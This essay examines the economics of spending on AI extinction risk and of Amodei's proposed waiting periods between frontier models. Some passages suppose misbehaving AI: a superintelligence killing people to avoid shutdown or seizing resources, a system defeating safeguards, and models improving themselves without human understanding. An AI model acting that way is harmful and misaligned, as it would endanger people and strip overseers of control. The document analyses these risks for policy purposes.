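Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and nothing else is uncertain. In the published model, a government that must choose a budget now should spend 15.8% of GDP, exactly as if it knew the risk to be 1%. This is Howard's result about the mean. The benefit of any given budget is proportional to the risk, so only the average risk matters. If the government knew the risk, the best budget would be zero at 0.1% and about 23% of GDP at 1.9%. Those two budgets average about 11% rather than 15.8% because the best budget can't fall below zero and grows more slowly than the risk does.

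Uncertainty about effectiveness can't be reduced to an average in this way, because the benefit of spending isn't proportional to effectiveness. A government can still choose the single budget with the highest expected welfare across all of Jones's ranges. By the published equations, that budget is about 10.6% of GDP, compared with 8.1% for the average of the optimal budgets in individual runs. If lost consumption counts in every year, the best single budget is zero, but the average stays above zero because spending is still optimal in some runs. The average of the optimal budgets can therefore be too low or too high.

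The runs also draw each number independently, which leaves out any tendency for high values to occur together. Suppose again that the risk is 0.1% or 1.9%, and that spending can remove either 10% or 90% of it. If the two are independent, the removable risk averages 0.5 percentage points. It averages 0.14 points if the more dangerous systems are also harder to make safe, and 0.86 points, about six times as much, if they are easier to make safe.

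There are reasons to expect links of this kind. A system able to defeat most safeguards would raise the risk and make research on safeguards less productive. Jones observed in an earlier paper that the AI most likely to make people rich is also most likely to endanger them. Life is worth more to richer people, so the risk and the value of life may both be high at once, which would raise the best budget.

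### What the money buys

In the simple formula, a tenfold error in any factor changes the answer tenfold, so the factor with the widest range matters most. The top of Jones's range for the value of life is three times the bottom. The medians for the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 study differed by a factor of about 200. There is no comparable survey on the effectiveness of spending, but Jones's two calculations give different values for it. At a budget of 1.8% of GDP, the full model implies an elasticity of about 0.06, six times the figure in the simple formula.

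Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan's model of an AI company instead uses a figure fitted to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that figure, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly danger about every three months. If the research were a quarter as productive, each halving would take about a year.

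Spending could increase the danger, since some safety research also makes AI more capable. Jones's ranges for the effectiveness of spending exclude this possibility because they don't go below zero. If the elasticity were equally likely to be 0.03 or −0.01, its average would still be 0.01, and the simple formula would give the same 1.8%. But the spending would then have an even chance of increasing the danger, so the government would have a strong reason to find out which kinds of research help before spending most of the money.

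Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) whether spending on safety can be separated from the speed of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the speed. Lashkari also suggested using maximin expected value instead of a single probability. That would raise the budget if only the risk is ambiguous, but lower it to zero if the money might achieve nothing.

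### What governments pay to avoid asteroids

Past spending offers another way to estimate the value of life in this setting. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looked at American spending on asteroid defence. By her rough figures, the programme cost about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's comparable figure, after allowing for ten years of ageing, is $7.5 million.

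If the value people place on their lives is ten times lower, the simple formula gives 0.18% instead of 1.8%. But low spending doesn't prove that people value their lives so little when everyone is in danger. Chevalier suggests that the public may not understand very small probabilities well enough to demand more. Countries can also rely on each other to pay, because deflecting an asteroid or making an AI system safer protects everybody. People might also judge extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. If they judge it worse, as many do, Jones's method undervalues prevention.

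### Gans's doubts

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present the paper and raised two objections in his newsletter. First, he argued that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Second, he argued that a superintelligent system would have no reason to kill people to avoid being shut down, because people would have no reason to threaten something so useful. He thinks the more serious risks come earlier, when malicious people can use AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent.

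His point about slowing AI is a claim about effectiveness. If he is right, a safety budget that leaves the pace of development unchanged removes almost none of the risk, and the best amount to spend in Jones's model would be little or nothing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes an alternative in which the company moves computing power from paying customers to safety research and keeps developing new models on schedule. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid development. Slowing down is therefore not the only possible remedy in principle, but Gan's result depends on the same unmeasured productivity of safety research.

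Gans's argument about motives is weaker, because it covers only an AI that kills in self-defence. An AI could also take energy or land that people need and use it for something else. Still, the incentives of such a system deserve more attention than Jones gives them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. If a government thought there was an even chance that Gans was right, and that the risk would then be zero, it should halve its estimate of the risk. That would halve the budget in the simple formula. In the corrected full model, lowering the estimate from 4% to 2% would remove the justification for spending.

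### Growth against extinction

Jones's earlier paper asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10

The ratio on the left is about 6 for Americans today, and it rises as they get richer. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while with a coefficient of 2 or more, wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

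| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio on the right falls to 5. Life is already worth more than that, so people should stop immediately, whatever the coefficient is.

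Averaging the best answers led to too little spending on safety in the budget example, and here it leads to far too much risk. Suppose the coefficient is 1 and the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. The best period of use is 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and zero if it is 2%. Using AI for the average of the two, 20 years, would bring a 26% risk of extinction. Someone who has to choose before knowing the yearly risk should stop after about seven and a half years, with a risk of about 11%.

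Jones also worked out the largest one-off risk worth taking for AI that brings infinite consumption immediately. With a coefficient of 1, any risk short of certain death is acceptable. With a coefficient of 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't pass, so the limit is 7.1% for 2 and 2.6% for 3.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Avoiding cancer and avoiding extinction both give a person more years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones acknowledges that in the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should set a lower limit on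 risk.

### Small risks and large sacrifices

Two other economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), reached much more cautious conclusions with a similar method. *The Economics of p(doom)*, their revision of a 2025 paper, compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI that takes control of the economy and makes it grow by 30% a year. In their preferred case, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner should accept the AI only if humanity would survive for at least another 196 years. If the risk instead rises with consumption towards a ceiling, the planner should accept a ceiling of at most about 1 in 11,000 a year.

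They also calculated what people would pay to eliminate the danger. For this they used a coefficient of 1, which makes growth more attractive than their preferred 1.5 does. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Eliminating a long-run risk that never exceeds one in a million a year would still be worth 1% of consumption at a discount rate of 3%, and 78% at 0.2%.

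The 87.5% is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year. Losing seven eighths of it returns people to the level of about seven years earlier. These payments are also for complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide, so they are not budgets for safety research. Growiec and Prettner have better support for their claim that present spending is tiny compared with what people would pay if the spending worked.

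Their limit of 0.28% depends on a choice that has little to do with AI. In their model, life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, which puts people so close to maximum wellbeing that more growth adds almost nothing. If consumption today were only 100 times the subsistence level, the acceptable risk would be about 6%. Jones avoids this problem by setting the value of life to match what people pay for safety. The coefficient of risk aversion matters even more in Growiec and Prettner's model. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable immediate risk from 45% to about 1 in 87,000.

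### Several catastrophes at once

These calculations all consider AI nearly alone, but societies also face pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging such dangers one at a time can lead to policies far from the best. Even if preventing each catastrophe would be worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be the best policy.

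To see why, suppose there are four dangers, and preventing each costs 20% of today's consumption. Suppose also that the loss of wellbeing from lower consumption is 1 divided by the share of consumption left, minus 1, which corresponds to a coefficient of risk aversion of 2. Preventing any one danger adds 0.4 to wellbeing.

| Programmes adopted | Consumption left | Extra cost of the latest programme | Benefit of the latest programme |
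|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Each programme passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the government should adopt only one. Every programme makes people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts them more. This hardly matters when programmes cost a thousandth of GDP, but it matters a great deal when the proposed budget for AI alone is 8% or 16% of GDP.

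Removing one danger to life can also make it more valuable to remove another. If AI and a pandemic each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, independently, removing the AI danger raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. Removing the pandemic as well raises it from 50% to 100%, which saves twice as many expected lives. Jones allows for other dangers by giving the future less weight, and expects the effect to be small because the other risks are small. That is reasonable for natural dangers such as asteroids, but less so for engineered pandemics, which AI could make more likely by helping people design pathogens, or less likely by helping them develop vaccines. A government can't set its budgets for AI and pandemics separately if spending on one changes the risk from the other.

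## Whether to wait before building a stronger AI model

Funding safety research achieves little if stronger systems arrive before anyone can use the results. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, therefore wants the law to limit the speed of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He suggests requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government has to decide whether to require this wait even though nobody knows how dangerous skipping it would be.

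### The case for a waiting period

AI companies already use their models to write code and filter data for later models, and Amodei doesn't object to this. He worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks models may be able to do this soon. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

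In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing harm needs time to keep up with what the models can do. His November essay also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, the case for waiting depends on how much waiting would lower that risk.

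The wait is one of five principles in the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the others: risk assessments whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, outside testing that can block a model, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and thresholds that hold back more capable models unless safety improves to match. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

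Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems. So extra time can be useful, though the number of problems fixed doesn't show how much the danger fell.

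The progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company that did without it for 90 days would lose about 45 days of progress, or less if it kept using older models. If a future model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose about 81 days. The loss is therefore largest when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when Amodei thinks people most need the wait.

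### Capture, rivals and lost benefits

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

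This objection applies better to audits and resident evaluators than to the waiting period, which delays whoever has the strongest model. Makers of small custom models would be exempt unless they came close to the frontier. A newcomer that got that close would still face the fixed costs, so some loss of competition should count as a drawback of the plan. Sacks's charge is a good reason to check Amodei's claims about the danger independently, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

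In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised the related worry that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down in the September essay. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A wait required by law partly answers this, particularly if an independent agency can lengthen it, as Amodei proposes.

Rivals abroad are a harder problem. The leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each wait delayed them by a full 90 days and Chinese companies didn't wait, two to four waits would use up that lead. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A law would at least solve the problem between American companies,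 because it would bind all of them. Without one, Anthropic has chosen a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends, which The Straits Times attributes to competition and pressure from investors.

Waiting could also lead to more deaths by delaying cures that AI would help find. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point 90 days later would mean about 1.5 million more deaths. But a wait that lowered the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation among the 8 billion people now alive.

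Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the waits are far too short. Suppose it takes six more generations of models to reach one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether, whatever its competitors do. Amodei had already argued that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

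### One decision under three rules

An example with made-up numbers can show how much the choice depends on the decision rule. Suppose waiting causes 20 units of harm, through lost benefits and lost ground to rivals, while proceeding causes 1 unit if the sceptics' model of AI is right and 100 if the model of those worried about AI is right.

| Choice | Cost if the sceptics are right | Cost if the worried are right | Largest cost | Largest regret |
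|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Proceed | 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Maximin favours waiting because the largest possible loss is 20 from waiting and 100 from building now. Minimax regret, which compares how far each choice can fall short of the best one, also favours waiting, because waiting falls short by at most 19 and building now by as much as 80.

If the pessimistic model has probability w of being right, the expected loss from proceeding is 1 + 99w, which is more than 20 when w is above about 19%. A government could therefore think the sceptics are four times as likely to be right and still be nearly indifferent between proceeding and waiting.

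This 19% is the probability that the more pessimistic model is correct, so it isn't a p(doom). If the disaster's harm would be 400, expected harms of 1 and 100 correspond to a 0.25% and a 25% chance of disaster. This gap is narrower than the one between the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 study. The government should then wait if its overall probability of disaster, averaged over the two models, is above 5%.

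The example also assumes that waiting removes the whole danger, which Häggström would deny. If waiting removed only half, the probability in the worried model would have to be about 39% to justify it. If waiting removed less than a fifth, it would be worse than proceeding under both models, and even the most cautious government should proceed or look for a better precaution.

### If waiting could backfire

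In a third model, a less careful rival takes the lead during the wait, so waiting causes a harm of 70 and proceeding causes none. With this model added, both cautious rules still favour waiting, but the result changes if the harm from waiting is larger.

| Cost of waiting in the third model | Largest cost, wait or proceed | Largest regret, wait or proceed | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
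| 70 | 70 or 100 | 70 or 80 | Wait | Wait |
| 90 | 90 or 100 | 90 or 80 | Wait | Proceed |
| 120 | 120 or 100 | 120 or 80 | Proceed | Proceed |

The switch does not depend on how likely the backfire is. Suppose the worried model has a probability of 50% and the third model only 1%. With the backfire at 120, waiting has an expected loss of 21 and proceeding has one of about 50, yet both cautious rules now favour proceeding. An opponent of the wait can therefore reverse either rule's recommendation by describing a bad enough consequence of waiting, and a supporter can reverse it again by describing a worse consequence of proceeding.

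Expected value responds more gradually. If the third model has a probability of 10%, waiting is justified only when the worried model has a probability of at least about 24% if the harm from the backfire is 70, or about 29% if the harm is 120. Concern about China is then a reason to want more evidence of danger before waiting, and how much more depends on how likely and how bad losing the lead would be.

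### What it is worth to learn first

Return to the two-model example, and give the worried model a probability of 10%. A government that has to choose now should proceed, at an expected cost of

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

If it could first learn which model is right, it would wait only if the worried model turned out to be correct. The expected cost would fall to

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9

Learning the truth is therefore worth up to 8 units.

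A second government might face the same odds but have nothing to learn, because the outcome depends on accidents that nobody can foresee. It is sure that proceeding has a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and a 90% chance of a loss of 1, and no research would change its expected loss of 10.9. Howard's result that only the mean matters holds for both governments if they must choose now. But second-order uncertainty matters once learning is possible, so the first government should spend money or time on research before it decides, while the second should not.

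| Probability of the worried model | Expected cost if choosing now | Expected cost if learning first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 19% | 19.8 | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 20.0 | 18.1 | 1.9 |

Information is most valuable when the probability is near 19%, where the choice between building and waiting is closest. Someone who is almost sure which option is right has little reason to seek it.

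Real tests are imperfect. If the worried model has a 10% probability of being true, a safety test that is right 80% of the time, whichever model is true, is worth about 3 units, compared with 8 for a perfect test. A test that is right less than about 68% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a warning the worried model's probability would be below 19% and the government would still proceed.

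The chance to run a test is a better argument for a short wait than the delay itself. Suppose a 90-day wait causes the loss of 20 units, which builds up evenly, so that a 14-day wait loses about 3. A company waits 14 days, runs the 80% test, and completes the 90 days only if the test gives a warning. Its expected loss is 10.2, slightly less than the 10.9 from proceeding at once. The gain disappears if the company has no good test or would ignore a warning. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but it would be judging its own progress.

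Waiting a few months may also reveal little, since even the most informative questions in the 2023 study would hardly have narrowed the disagreement.

### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions of this kind for the natural environment. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that a cost-benefit analysis misses when it treats the choice as now or never. This is true even for a government with no aversion to risk or ambiguity.

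Most of the value of learning first in the AI example comes from irreversibility. Suppose that people could detect the danger after proceeding and shut the system down, reducing the loss under the worried model from 100 to 30. With that model at 10%, the expected loss from proceeding would be 3.9. Learning first would reduce it to 2.9, a gain of 1 unit instead of 8.

According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a transformative technology more slowly when a disaster would do great damage. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a regulator needs some idea of the damage in advance to apply this result.

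Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A careful company that loses its lead may never regain it, and some people may die before a delayed cure arrives. Waiting also achieves little if the evidence appears only in stronger systems that nobody has built. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem because the wait begins after a company has trained the new model, so testers can examine that model before the company uses it to help build another.

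### Writing the disasters down first

A government may not even know which models to put in the table. Carpenter and colleagues think this is worse than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can give even a rough probability to an event nobody has imagined. They also warn against assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen.

Their remedy adapts an exercise from terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers a detailed scenario, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks what it would cost them. For AI, an agency would write a catastrophe scenario and send it to underwriters, who would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine their answers with the estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the result, and repeat the process with a new scenario.

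Analysts who skip this exercise will tend to underestimate the risk. For example, a disaster with a 1% chance each year and a cost of $500 billion adds $5 billion a year to expected losses. If an analyst who skips the exercise has a one-in-five chance of thinking of that disaster without it, their estimate will leave out $4 billion a year on average.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers separate from the underwriters to guard against the opposite mistake. People who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability, which an underwriter is free to put near zero. This works only if the underwriters don't share the writers' fears. If they do, one inflated estimate could justify a ban, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance it.

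No one can check the estimates of harm against reality before a disaster happens. Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes that the errors in these estimates average out to zero. Even then, an agency that acts on the scenario with the highest estimated harm is likely to be acting on an overestimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Underwriters also learn to estimate risk from events that recur and lead to claims, and human extinction can do neither.

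### Preparing without probabilities

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to plan for AI crises without using probabilities. They argue that governments that rank risks by likelihood and impact can prepare for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't cover a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid.

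They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone intends the harm, rather than the most likely ones. For each scenario, they asked which government capabilities (such as containing an AI system already in use) would help, whether officials could improvise them in time, and whether anything else could take their place. They then ranked the capabilities under five rules. One rule counts how often a capability helps without serious side effects, and another considers only the most severe scenarios.

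In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The team considers this ranking tentative, but suggests that if a larger study confirms it, a government could start preparing before agreeing on probabilities or on how cautious to be.

Some of this agreement comes from the design, because four of the five rules require a capability to be at least moderately effective. The fifth rule counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, and its results were different. Containing systems in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%.

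Even without probabilities, the method implicitly gives some risks more weight than others through its mix of scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. In an older American planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

The method doesn't determine how much to spend or when, so it can't show whether a company should wait 14 days, 90 days or not at all. It is more useful for deciding how officials should use the wait. Some loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that acquired only half of them during a wait might gain very little protection.

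A longer wait also requires companies to trust one another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who preferred to cooperate stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. The paper proposes a public registry where companies and governments would file in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, perhaps with a bond they would lose if they didn't do it.

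Anthropic could use such a registry to promise to wait 90 days if OpenAI and Google promised the same. The companies would have to agree on how to tell when a new model is so much more capable than the last one that the wait should begin, but not on the probability of disaster.
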